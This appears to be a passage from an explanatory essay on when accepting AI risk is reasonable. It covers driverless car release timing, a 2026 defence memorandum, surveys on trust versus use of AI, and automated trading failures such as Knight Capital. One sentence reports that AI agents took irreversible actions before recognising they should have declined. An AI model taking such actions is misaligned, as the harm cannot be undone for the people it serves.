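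If Brundage read the post correctly, the approach it describes falls short of a measured risk. A company may have no proof of danger only because it hasn't looked, and it can't weigh a loss it hasn't estimated. OpenAI's releases are also gradual only in capability. Each model may be only a little more capable than the last, but it can reach a huge number of people at once, while Sotala's junior employee makes mistakes in one office. A harm that happens once in a million conversations happens about 1,000 times in a billion.

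### Cars that are slightly safer than people

Delaying driverless cars until they are safer can lead to more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who compared the number of deaths in 500 possible futures. In one, Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and by 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In another, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every future that Kalra and Groves examined.

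Releasing the cars early did better than waiting, partly because they start saving lives 20 years earlier and partly because they improve as they drive. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that developers could improve the cars just as quickly without many of them on the road, which they would have to do for waiting to work as well. Kalra still didn't recommend selling the cars as soon as they were slightly better than people. She feared that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right time was probably somewhere between the early and late release dates. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said he had no influence on the research.

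The comparison depends on knowing that the cars are 10% safer, although Kalra herself said that no accepted method could establish this. She and Paddock had calculated a year earlier that test-driving alone would take far too long. But the harm from being wrong depends on how many miles the cars drive. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars covered 5% of all miles and were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, about 185 more people would die each year. If they covered 80%, about 3,000 more would die. A slow introduction therefore limits the harm, provided that somebody counts the crashes and can take the cars off the road.

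### Speed as a reason

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the US defence department, now called the Department of War (2026), told its leaders to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the same memorandum, the department lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not fixed by law, and asks for the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. The planned uses range from office work to battle management and "kill chain execution", the process of finding and attacking a target. In the paper *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney, a US Navy officer, calls the memorandum an unambiguous mandate for adopting AI at wartime speed.

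The memorandum compares two risks, as the argument for measured risk requires, but it estimates neither. It mainly orders measurements of speed, use and effect on missions, and sets no limit on the worst loss. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes the secretary, Pete Hegseth, describing obstacles such as testing as "operational risks". Nobody can tell how much testing to give up for speed without some idea of what the tests would find, even though an enemy that adopts AI first might well be a greater danger than a faulty AI system.

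Suppose that in the worked example, as in the case of competitive pressure, staying out costs the firm $30 a task. Using the system without checks is then better than staying out at error rates up to 11.9%, and using it with checks is better up to 45%. But the $5 check is still worth paying for at any error rate above 1.6%, as before. Urgency is a good reason to use a worse system, but it justifies dropping the checks only if they take so long that the delay itself does damage, which may be true when a missile is approaching but rarely is when someone is writing a procurement report.

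### Risks that other people bear

The firm in the worked example pays for its own errors. Suppose instead that a benefits office uses the same system, saves $20 on each correct decision, and wrongly denies a claimant $400 each time the system fails. At an error rate of 4%, the system still passes if the office counts the claimants' losses as its own, because gains exceed losses by an average of $3.20 a claim. Yet one claimant in 25 loses $400 so that the office can save $20 on each of the others, and none of the claimants agreed to this. If the office could find the errors, it could repay every victim in full and still come out ahead.

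Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, make a similar but broader objection. They found that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act treated an AI system as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable, and in their view trustworthiness and acceptable risk are different things. Whether a risk is acceptable is partly a moral judgement, and the proposal left it mostly to developers, with no role for the people the systems make decisions about. Citizens often can't avoid a public service that uses AI, and they pay for it through their taxes.

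Laux and colleagues think developers and institutions have to maintain trustworthiness through repeated checks, communication and accountability, so they consider it futile to label a complex system trustworthy before it goes on the market. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* is more sympathetic to the Act. Most people can't inspect an AI system, so risk controls and the CE mark, which shows that a product conforms to EU rules, give them substitute signs of trustworthiness. The value of those signs depends on who awards them, and Laux and colleagues point out that developers can choose which outside assessor to pay.

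Someone who favours measured risks can accept most of this, because the view doesn't depend on a system being trustworthy. The firm with a 10% error rate claims only that using its system with checks is worthwhile. The objection is more serious when the person who calls a risk acceptable doesn't bear it. Laux and colleagues mention a Dutch program that predicted welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods, one of several public systems that drew wide criticism and went out of use. Residents had no way to decline its risks, even if officials considered them acceptable.

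### Failures that strike everyone at once

A risk that is small for each user can be large for all of them together. Suppose 1,000 firms each give the same AI model ten tasks a week, 1% of the answers are wrong, and each wrong answer costs a firm $400. If the errors are independent, the firms lose about $40,000 a week in total, and this amount varies little. Now suppose instead that the model makes no errors except when a fault, which has a 1% chance of occurring each week, makes every answer wrong. The average loss is the same, but in a bad week the firms lose $4 million. Each firm loses only $4,000, which it can probably afford, so none has a strong reason to prepare for the fault. An insurer or customer that the firms share would face the whole $4 million loss.

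The firms also learn little from one another about faults that strike them all in the same week. They complete 520,000 tasks in a year, but this gives them only 52 trials for such a fault, one per week. After a year without one, an observer who started with a uniform prior would still expect a 1.9% chance of the fault each week, or about one fault a year. Adopting the model a few firms at a time would not lengthen the record, but the first fault would hit fewer of them.

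Irreversible harm removes the chance to respond to an error. Wang and colleagues cite cases in which AI agents took an irreversible action and only afterwards recognised that they should have declined. Money is usually replaceable, so the firm can treat a lost $400 as the price of learning that its system is unreliable, but a hospital can't treat a patient's death that way. Irreversible harms also make waiting more valuable, because someone who waits can still act later but can't undo the harm once it happens.

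### When the risk is reasonable

The argument works best for a firm that risks its own money, or that can find and compensate anyone it harms. Something outside the AI system must limit the total loss, even if the system makes many small mistakes or fails for many users at once. The firm's checks must be able to detect the kinds of error the system actually makes, soon enough for the firm to act on them, and the firm must remain able to stop using the system. Under these conditions, it can start with very little evidence, as the firm with the $40 tasks did, and use the system's record to decide how much more to delegate.

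A trading company that gives a model a small part of its own fund can meet all of these conditions. A slow introduction of driverless cars meets some of them, but other road users haven't agreed to the risk, and nobody can compensate those who are killed. Kalra and Groves's argument depends instead on the claim that human drivers would kill more people than driverless cars would. If true, that is a good reason to accept the risk, but showing that it is true requires some of the same evidence demanded by people who want proof before use.

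## Whether distrust keeps people from using AI

The co-founder who argued with Sotala expected executives who distrust AI to keep it out of important decisions. BDI expected consumers to use AI they distrust in exchange for a small saving. Most of the evidence since then is about consumers and employees, because pollsters can ask them how often they use AI and how much they trust it.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a random sample of 1,397 American adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March 2026. It found that 51% had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025, and that the share who had never used AI had fallen from 33% to 27%. Trust barely changed over the same period. Asked how much of the time they thought they could trust AI-generated information, 21% answered "most of the time" or "almost all of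 the time", compared with 22% a year earlier (Quinnipiac University, 2025). Another 49% said "only some of the time" and 27% said "hardly ever".

Of all Americans, 51% had used AI for research, but only 25% mostly trusted it or gave no answer about trust. At least 26% must therefore have used it for research while trusting it only some of the time or hardly ever. Strong distrust could still keep some people from using AI. As many people hardly ever trust AI as have never used it, and the two groups could largely overlap. They probably don't overlap completely, because a quarter of those who say they know a great deal about AI also hardly ever trust it, and most of them have presumably tried it.

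Trust also does little to explain who uses AI at work. Among employed Americans, 50% of college graduates used it in their jobs, against 22% of people without a degree. Yet graduates and non-graduates overall trust AI about equally, with 22% and 19% trusting it at least most of the time. Generation Z, the adults born from 1997 onwards, trusted AI most but used it least at work, though figures for a single generation are rough because the sample included only 800 employed people. The kind of job seems to matter more, since 49% of white-collar workers used AI and 18% of blue-collar workers did. Deep distrust may still keep people from using AI, even if mild distrust doesn't, since 32% of non-graduates hardly ever trust it, compared with 19% of graduates.

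### Other questions, other gaps

Other surveys also find that many people use AI without much trust, but the size of the gap between use and trust depends on the question. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes the largest survey, led by Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey with the accounting firm KPMG. YouGov asked Americans how much they trust AI to recommend things or provide information. The public relations firm Edelman surveyed people in five countries for *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025).

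| Survey | Sample and date | Use | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 US adults, March 2026 | 51% have used AI for research | 21% think they can trust its information most or almost all of the time |
| YouGov | 1,287 US adults, December 2025 | 35% use AI weekly | 31% trust it "somewhat" or "a lot" |
| University of Melbourne | Over 48,000 people in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | 66% intentionally use AI with some regularity | 46% are willing to trust it |
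| Edelman | 5,000 people in 5 countries, October 2025 | 37% of US employees use AI weekly in their jobs | 32% of Americans trust it |

The Melbourne study counted only intentional use. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that about half of the respondents don't feel they understand AI or when and how it is used, so actual use is probably higher. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed before ChatGPT came out in 2022, people became less trusting and more worried as adoption increased. But AP-NORC (2026) found that confidence in AI-generated information improved in the United States between 2024 and 2026, while daily use of chatbots rose from 6% to 11%.

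Ipsos' *People don’t trust AI tools, but use them anyway* reports that two thirds of Americans who use AI agree with the statement in its title. This looks like the most direct evidence for BDI's view. But in the same survey, most people familiar with AI trusted it to be accurate, consistent and unbiased, and 89% trusted it to be fast. Their distrust was mainly about privacy. Many of them may therefore expect a chatbot to answer correctly but distrust what the company will do with their questions.

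The 84% of programmers who "used" AI in 2025 included people who only planned to. According to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 78.5% were using it and another 5.3% expected to start soon. Stack Overflow then changed its questions for the 2026 survey, which drew 30,903 valid responses between 23 June and 5 August. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% use no AI tools. Libnanews' *Developers* reports that almost half trust AI when they can easily verify its work, but only 6.6% would trust it with important decisions.

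These answers can't extend the earlier trend. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow used to ask about AI in the "development process" and now asks about AI in a person's role at work. The respondents are also volunteers, whom Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list. Still, the new answers make the earlier gap less puzzling, because a programmer who trusts little beyond what she can check has no reason to stop using AI for code she can test.

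### People who stay away

Gallup provides the best evidence that adoption has limits. In the last quarter of 2025, 49% of American employees said they never used AI at work, according to *AI use deepens, but adoption stalls* (2026). Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that the share who used it at least a few times a year rose from 46% that quarter to 50% in February 2026. By August it was 53%, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but only 16% used AI daily.

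People who don't use AI don't necessarily distrust it. In *AI in the Workplace*, Kemp compares employees who never use the AI their employer provides with those who use it infrequently.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Concerned about data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
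| Don't believe AI can assist with their work | 39% | 22% |

Concern about privacy is a kind of distrust, but it is nearly as common among people who use AI occasionally as among those who never do, so it can't explain much of the difference between them. Ethical opposition and doubts about usefulness differ much more between the two groups, but neither necessarily involves distrust. Someone who objects to AI on ethical grounds may think it works well, and an employee who sees no use for it may never have needed to decide whether to trust it. Doubts about usefulness are harder to classify than ethical opposition, since a person might think AI can't help because its answers would be unreliable.

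Employers' actions strongly predict how often employees use AI. Among employees with AI available, Kemp found that 78% of those who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are frequent users, compared with 44% of the rest. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) analysed Gallup data on more than 30,000 American employees between 2023 and early 2026. People who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week, after he accounted for demographic differences and workplace practices. Trust in the organisation's leaders was independently associated with a difference of less than 2 points.

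Makridis's result concerns trust in leaders, so it doesn't show that trust in AI is unimportant. Employees who use AI every day may also be more likely to notice that a strategy exists. But he found that growth since 2024 came mainly from occasional users becoming frequent ones rather than from new people starting. If distrust were the main obstacle, it would have to be holding back both people who never start and people who use AI only occasionally.

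### When trust and use rise together

In its summary of the five-country poll, Edelman describes trust as one of the most powerful forces in whether AI adoption accelerates or stalls. Edelman reports that trust in AI was 87% in China, where 60% of employees used AI at least weekly in their jobs. The corresponding figures were 67% and 61% in Brazil, 39% and 38% in Germany, 36% and 37% in the UK, and 32% and 37% in the United States.

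The correlation between those two sets of numbers is about 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. But it comes almost entirely from the difference between China and Brazil and the three richer countries. Chinese respondents trusted AI far more than Brazilians did but used it no more at work. Any of the many other differences between these two groups of countries could produce the same correlation.

Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) plots trust against intentional use at work for a larger group of countries and shows a similar pattern. India and Nigeria are at the top on both measures, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic are low. Gillespie suggests that AI offers greater relative benefits and opportunities to people in emerging economies. If so, those benefits could raise both trust and use without either causing the other.

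The same association appears among individuals. Stack Overflow (2026) reported that 47% of programmers who used AI weekly named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with it, compared with 38% of daily users. Choudhury and Shamszare (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of User Trust on the Adoption and Use of ChatGPT*, surveyed 607 American adults. Their statistical model, built around trust, explained about half of the variation in people's intention to use ChatGPT but only about a tenth in how much they reported using it, so intentions are a poor substitute for behaviour here. Because everyone in the sample already used ChatGPT at least once a month, the study can't show whether distrust had kept other people from starting.

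Trust and AI use can be strongly correlated even if trust has no effect on use. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, half of whom do work that AI is good at. In that half, 80% use AI and 60% trust it. In the other half, 20% use it and 20% trust it. Suppose also that within each half, people who trust AI are no more likely to use it than people who don't. Across the whole firm, 65% of those who trust AI would still use it, compared with 40% of those who don't. A consultant who saw only the totals might recommend a campaign to build trust, but it would not increase use.

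Using AI can also lead people to trust it. Edelman calls hands-on experience "the fastest route to trust", which implies that many people began using AI before they trusted it much. If disappointed users give up, the remaining users will be more trusting on average, even if nobody's trust has risen. Distrust does reduce use among those who quit, but only after they have tried the system.

### Why people use what they distrust

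Much everyday use of AI has low stakes. Suppose someone choosing a film gains $1 from a correct chatbot answer and loses $2 from a wrong one. By the break-even rule, she should keep asking as long as fewer than a third of the answers are wrong. If she expects one in four to be wrong, she can use the chatbot every evening and truthfully tell a pollster that she trusts it only some of the time. In Quinnipiac's poll, 51% of respondents had used AI for research and only 20% for medical advice, though people also need medical advice less often.

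This also helps explain how trust can fall while use grows. If a manager at the firm in the worked example raises her estimate of the error rate from 2% to 4%, she trusts the system less but still has reason to use it, because her estimate is below the 4.8% limit. If her estimate rises from 4% to 6%, she should stop using the system unless she can check its output. A pollster might record the same loss of trust in both cases. We therefore can't tell much about adoption from the average level of trust unless we also know how many people are close to their limit.

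Many programmers use AI for high-stakes work without fully trusting it, so low stakes can't be the whole explanation for their use of it. The Japanese technology site @IT describes a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. In the survey, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but 58% used AI even for mission-critical services. They used it more often for prototypes (88%) than for software that customers use (73%).

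Checking partly explains why people use AI they don't fully trust. A firm that expects one error in ten can still profit if a cheap check catches most of them, and Stack Overflow's March 2026 article reports that only 1% of developers in its survey used AI alone, while 58% combined it with technical documentation. But only 48% of the developers in Sonar's survey always verified AI code before committing it (saving it to the project's history). Since only 4% fully trusted the code, at least 48% neither fully trusted it nor always checked it. In the Melbourne study, which covered employees generally, about two thirds said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

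Some of these employees may feel they have little choice. Half of those in the Melbourne study worried about being left behind if they did not use AI. This is the pressure from rivals described earlier, on a smaller scale. An employee whose manager expects her to use AI may do so without believing that it helps, and a pollster will still count her as a user, so use is a poor measure of approval.

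People also mean different things by trust. In a separate YouGov survey of 1,187 Americans four days later, 31% trusted AI to provide information or recommendations, but only 18% trusted it to make decisions or take actions. Someone could use a chatbot daily and still be among the 53% who distrust AI to make decisions or take actions. When people are asked only whether they "trust AI", each has to decide whether the question is about accuracy, privacy, the companies that make AI or the future of humanity.

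### What people do when a machine gives advice

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by controlling what people know about a system and watching whether they follow it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave participants forecasting tasks, such as predicting from application data how well business school students would do. Participants could earn money by choosing either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Some had first watched the model make forecasts and seen its mistakes.

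Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even though it was more accurate than the human forecasters. Even those who had watched it outperform a human were less likely to choose it. They seem to have forgiven human errors more easily than the model's.

This supports the view that distrust reduces use, but it also shows how the reaction can be a mistake. If the firm in the worked example starts with no opinion about its system, verifies 24 correct answers and then finds an error in the 25th, its estimate of the error rate rises from 3.8% to 7.4%. The firm shouldn't use the system unchecked at that rate, but with the $5 check it would still make about $7.60 a task. A manager who abandons the system because of the error gives up that money, and loses more if the clerk who takes over makes errors more often.

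In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same three researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found no initial aversion in most of the experiments in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Participants changed their own estimates more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than from a person. This result is compatible with the other three researchers' findings, because Logg and colleagues' participants generally had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. Together, the findings suggest that people can readily start to rely on an algorithm and then turn against it when it errs.

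An experiment with a robot had the opposite result. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot led each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove around in circles. A few minutes later, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot then pointed towards an unfamiliar exit, although participants could have left the way they came in. All 26 followed its directions, including the half who had just seen it get lost.

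None of the thirteen participants refused after a poor performance, but with so few people, the refusal rate in the wider population could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. In another test, the robot pointed six participants to a dark room with no visible way out, and only two left by the door they had used to enter.

Robinette and colleagues suspected that the robot had become an authority figure under the pressure of an emergency. In their earlier computer simulations, people had been less willing to follow a robot that had made mistakes. The participants may also have guessed that a university experiment wouldn't put them in real danger. If so, following the robot carried little risk. The study shows that people can rely on a robot despite its bad record, but it is weak evidence about how a hospital or a bank would choose a system after weeks of deliberation. Dietvorst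 and colleagues' participants were in a position closer to a firm's, because they had time to think, a clear alternative and money at stake.

Unlike the robot and the statistical model, language models explain their answers fluently. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began by expressing uncertainty in the first person, participants were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often, and got more questions right. Because the researchers changed the wording themselves, the difference can't be due to the kind of person who uses AI. This is good evidence that lower confidence can make people rely less on individual answers, but not that it makes them rely less on the system as a whole.

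People may also judge an answer more by its quality than by its source. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) showed people legal advice written by a language model or by lawyers. Participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice. This preference disappeared when the researchers told participants who had written the advice, but knowing that it came from an AI doesn't seem to have made them reject it. However, participants only said what they would do, and none of them had a legal problem of their own at stake.

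### What is left of the two views

The claim that people won't use AI they distrust is false for ordinary use. Tens of millions of Americans have used AI for research while doubting much of what it tells them, and many programmers use it for serious work without fully trusting or always checking the result. The policy claim that trust drives uptake is weaker than its supporters suggest, because the correlations behind it could exist even if trust had no effect on uptake. Still, seeing a system make errors, or reading that it is unsure, can lead people to rely on it less, and deep distrust may be one of several reasons why some people never start using AI.

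BDI's view fits the evidence better, but some people object to AI even when it is useful. Nearly half of American employees still use AI at work once a year or less, and many of them have ethical objections that saving money would not resolve. The surveys also provide little evidence about the losses that were supposed to drive adoption, which come later or fall on other people. They show that people use AI despite distrust, but low stakes and a preference for convenience can explain much of that use.

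Distrust may limit how much authority people give AI more than whether they use it. Only 6.6% of developers would trust AI with important decisions, and 68% of Americans told YouGov they would never trust it to act for them without reviewing each action. But people can relax the limits they state, as Willison did when he stopped reading every line of code.

The surveys are least informative about executives, the people the co-founder had in mind. In organisations that provide AI, 67% of leaders use it several times a week, compared with 46% of employees who manage nobody, so executives are hardly avoiding it. But Kemp attributes the difference to desk work such as writing, planning and analysis. An executive who drafts strategy memos with AI every morning may still refuse to let it choose the strategy, and survey questions about how often people use AI don't measure that.

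## Automated trading by financial firms

Financial firms have let software trade with their money for decades, though executives may hesitate to let AI choose a company's strategy. In 2016, Sotala offered automated trading as a counterexample to the co-founder's claim that managers would keep AI in an advisory role. Much trading software follows fixed rules and isn't AI in today's sense. It is still a good test of the claim, because it trades without asking for approval and a mistake can bankrupt the firm.

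### Why firms automated their trading

*Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law* (Kirilenko and Lo, 2013) describes algorithmic trading as the use of mathematical models, computers and telecommunications networks to automate the buying and selling of securities. Some programs choose what to buy, while others carry out a person's decision. A pension fund that asked for 500,000 shares at once would push up the price, so a program splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders. Market-making programs constantly offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and the firm keeps the difference.

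Financial firms automated trading partly to save labour. In 1969 the bank Wells Fargo began managing $6 million for the pension fund of Samsonite, the luggage maker, with equal amounts in each of 100 stocks. Because share prices moved, the bank had to rebalance the portfolio every month, which took so much work that it eventually gave up the strategy. Computers reduced both the labour and the human error in such work. Automation also benefited investors. When the New York Stock Exchange began sending out certain price quotes automatically in 2003, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed as a result, according to a study cited by Kirilenko and Lo.

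Speed then became a way to take business from rivals. Profits from market making went to the firms with the best connections, programs and access to customers' orders, whether or not they were registered as official market makers. By 2012, high-frequency trading, in which programs make huge numbers of trades a day, accounted for an estimated 40% to 60% of trading across financial markets. A market maker who changed prices by hand would have traded mostly with people who already knew those prices were out of date. Staying out of automated trading would have cost such a firm nearly all its business (this cost is K in the earlier discussion of rivals).

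Kirilenko and Lo feared that competition would also cause a "race to the bottom" in safety. Risk controls take time, so a firm that drops some of them can trade faster than its competitors. If the $5 check in the worked example made the firm too late to get the business, the firm would lose the whole $20 gain. Its only options would be to work without the check or not work at all.

### August 2007 and the Flash Crash

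Between 6 and 9 August 2007, hedge funds that used computer models to pick stocks suffered record losses. They bought some shares and bet against others, which was supposed to protect them from market-wide swings. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% of its value in a week. *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* quotes Goldman's finance chief, David Viniar, describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". On the usual bell curve, even one such move would be extremely unlikely in the lifetime of the universe, so several in a row meant that the estimates of risk were wrong.

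The funds were secretive, so Khandani and Lo simulated a well-known strategy of the same kind to work out what had happened. They concluded that one or more large funds had probably sold shares in a hurry to raise cash. Other funds held similar shares, lost money as prices moved, and had to sell as well. Khandani and Lo (2011) later examined transaction records and found that some market makers had also temporarily withdrawn their capital, starting on 8 August. Nobody has blamed a software fault. Each fund could have tested its model thoroughly on past prices without learning how many other funds would sell the same shares at the same time.

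The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 was much faster. An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought the contracts for about ten minutes, until they held as many as they were willing to, and then began selling them rapidly, often to one another.

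This trading increased the volume, so the program sold more. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume doubles, the program sells 1,800, even though no new buyer has appeared.

Other programs, which trade on price differences between markets, spread the fall to individual shares. The consulting company Accenture briefly traded at a penny a share. In a joint investigation, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices more than 60% away from their values moments before. Exchanges cancelled only those trades, so an investor who had sold at half price got nothing back. The main indices closed only about 3% down.

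Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, calls the sale of index futures a badly timed trade that "could have happened to anyone" and denies that the cause was systemic. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, finds no single culprit and describes how the disruption moved between markets within minutes. Chilton's account explains more, because a badly timed sale of index futures can explain a fall in the index but not why Accenture shares traded at a penny.

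### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 3 July 2012 the SEC approved a New York Stock Exchange programme that let the exchange compete with firms like Knight for small investors' orders. Knight had argued against the programme, which the exchange planned to start on 1 August. Knight had 29 days to get ready. It needed new code in SMARS, the router that split orders into smaller ones and sent them to market.

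The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the 2012 failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg, which would now have kept sending child orders after the parent order was complete. In 2012 Knight's new code reused the flag (an on-off setting) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight's engineers meant to delete the old code so that the flag would activate only the new function.

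From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician left it off one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Installing in stages, normally a sensible precaution, can have revealed little about how the servers would handle orders for the new programme, because none arrived until 1 August.

At about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems began sending automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

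When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. The trades were going into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, was not connected to order entry, so exceeding the limit did not stop the orders. PMON only showed trades that had already happened. It gave no alarm, fell behind when trading was heavy and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. While the router kept trading, engineers searched for the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers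 that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million and effectively wiped out its capital. Investors rescued Knight with $400 million within days, and in December it agreed to a takeover by GETCO, another trading firm.

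A working limit would have made this a minor incident. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the $2 million limit would have taken effect within the first second if it had blocked further orders. With losses in the same proportion to positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000. Even a $200 million limit would have stopped the router in under a minute and a half, with a loss of about $14 million.

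Knight already had technology to shut down trading automatically, which it used on some strategies in one of its trading groups when they lost too much. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. People who favour measured risks expect firms to learn from small losses before they suffer large ones, but Knight fixed only the system involved and didn't consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

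### Rules for trading software

Knight was already violating the SEC's market access rule before its router failed. The SEC had adopted the rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. Until then, some brokers had let customers send orders straight to an exchange without any checks, a practice known as naked access. Some relied on customers' assurances that the customers had suitable controls of their own. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, which would add up to $720 million of orders in two minutes.

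The rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be mistakes, before they reach the market. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that its controls comply. Knight's staff concluded that its controls complied, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. He didn't notice the wording and believed he was certifying that the controls complied.

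Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the failure had already cost Knight, so it gave the firm little extra reason to be careful. The episode also shows a risk of letting companies assess themselves, as the EU's AI Act mostly does, because they won't check for failures they haven't thought of.

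The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) contains more detailed rules, several of which address what went wrong at Knight. Before using a trading program, firms must test it separately from their live systems and set limits on prices, orders and positions. Once a year they must check that their systems can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

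| What happened at Knight | What the European rules require |
|---|---|
| Nobody noticed that one server lacked the new code. | A designated person reviews any material change to live systems in advance. |
| Staff didn't read 97 error messages. | Monitoring systems send alerts within five seconds of an unusual event. |
| The router kept repeating child orders. | After a set number of repeated executions, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on. |
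| The risk monitor couldn't stop orders. | The firm automatically blocks orders that threaten its own risk limits. |
| The router kept trading while engineers looked for the fault. | The firm can cancel all its outstanding orders at once and has a plan for shutting down its programs. |

Controls inside one firm can't stop a crash that involves many firms, so exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far too fast. During the Flash Crash, a five-second pause in the futures market halted the fall there, and US regulators afterwards introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*, in the handbook of the British regulator, the FCA, requires exchanges to have arrangements for managing volatility and for members' emergency shut-offs. In the United States, people who design trading algorithms must register,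 according to *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator.

Another flash crash hit the Nordic markets in 2022, although Daly had thought that circuit breakers and a proposed record of all trades left regulators little more to do about such crashes. The EU's European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national authorities then examined firms' controls. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had controls on orders before they reached the market, but that practices were "often divergent and not always robust". In the briefing, which isn't binding, ESMA tells firms to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, so that a program can't get stuck in a loop. Knight had failed more than 13 years earlier because it lacked this check.

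### The dispute over trading as a counterexample

Sotala cited Knight's loss in the 2016 discussion, but another participant replied that people watch trading systems carefully and that separate software limits what they can do. This participant thought the failure at Knight had nothing to do with AI, and that people make equally large errors by typing too many zeros. Trading systems are also simple. The sophisticated part typically only predicts prices, and turning the predictions into trades is usually straightforward. If a model malfunctions, engineers inspect it and fix it.

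Knight's experience is a poor argument for relying on people to monitor automated trading. Its staff noticed the problem almost at once but needed 45 minutes to stop it, partly because they couldn't tell where the trades were coming from. Knight had set a limit that could have helped, but the limit couldn't block orders. Limits that can block orders are a good answer to Sotala's argument. Sotala objected that software limits make no difference because they are software too. This objection is too strong, because a program that compares the shares a router has bought with the shares customers ordered can be far simpler than the router, and therefore much easier to verify.

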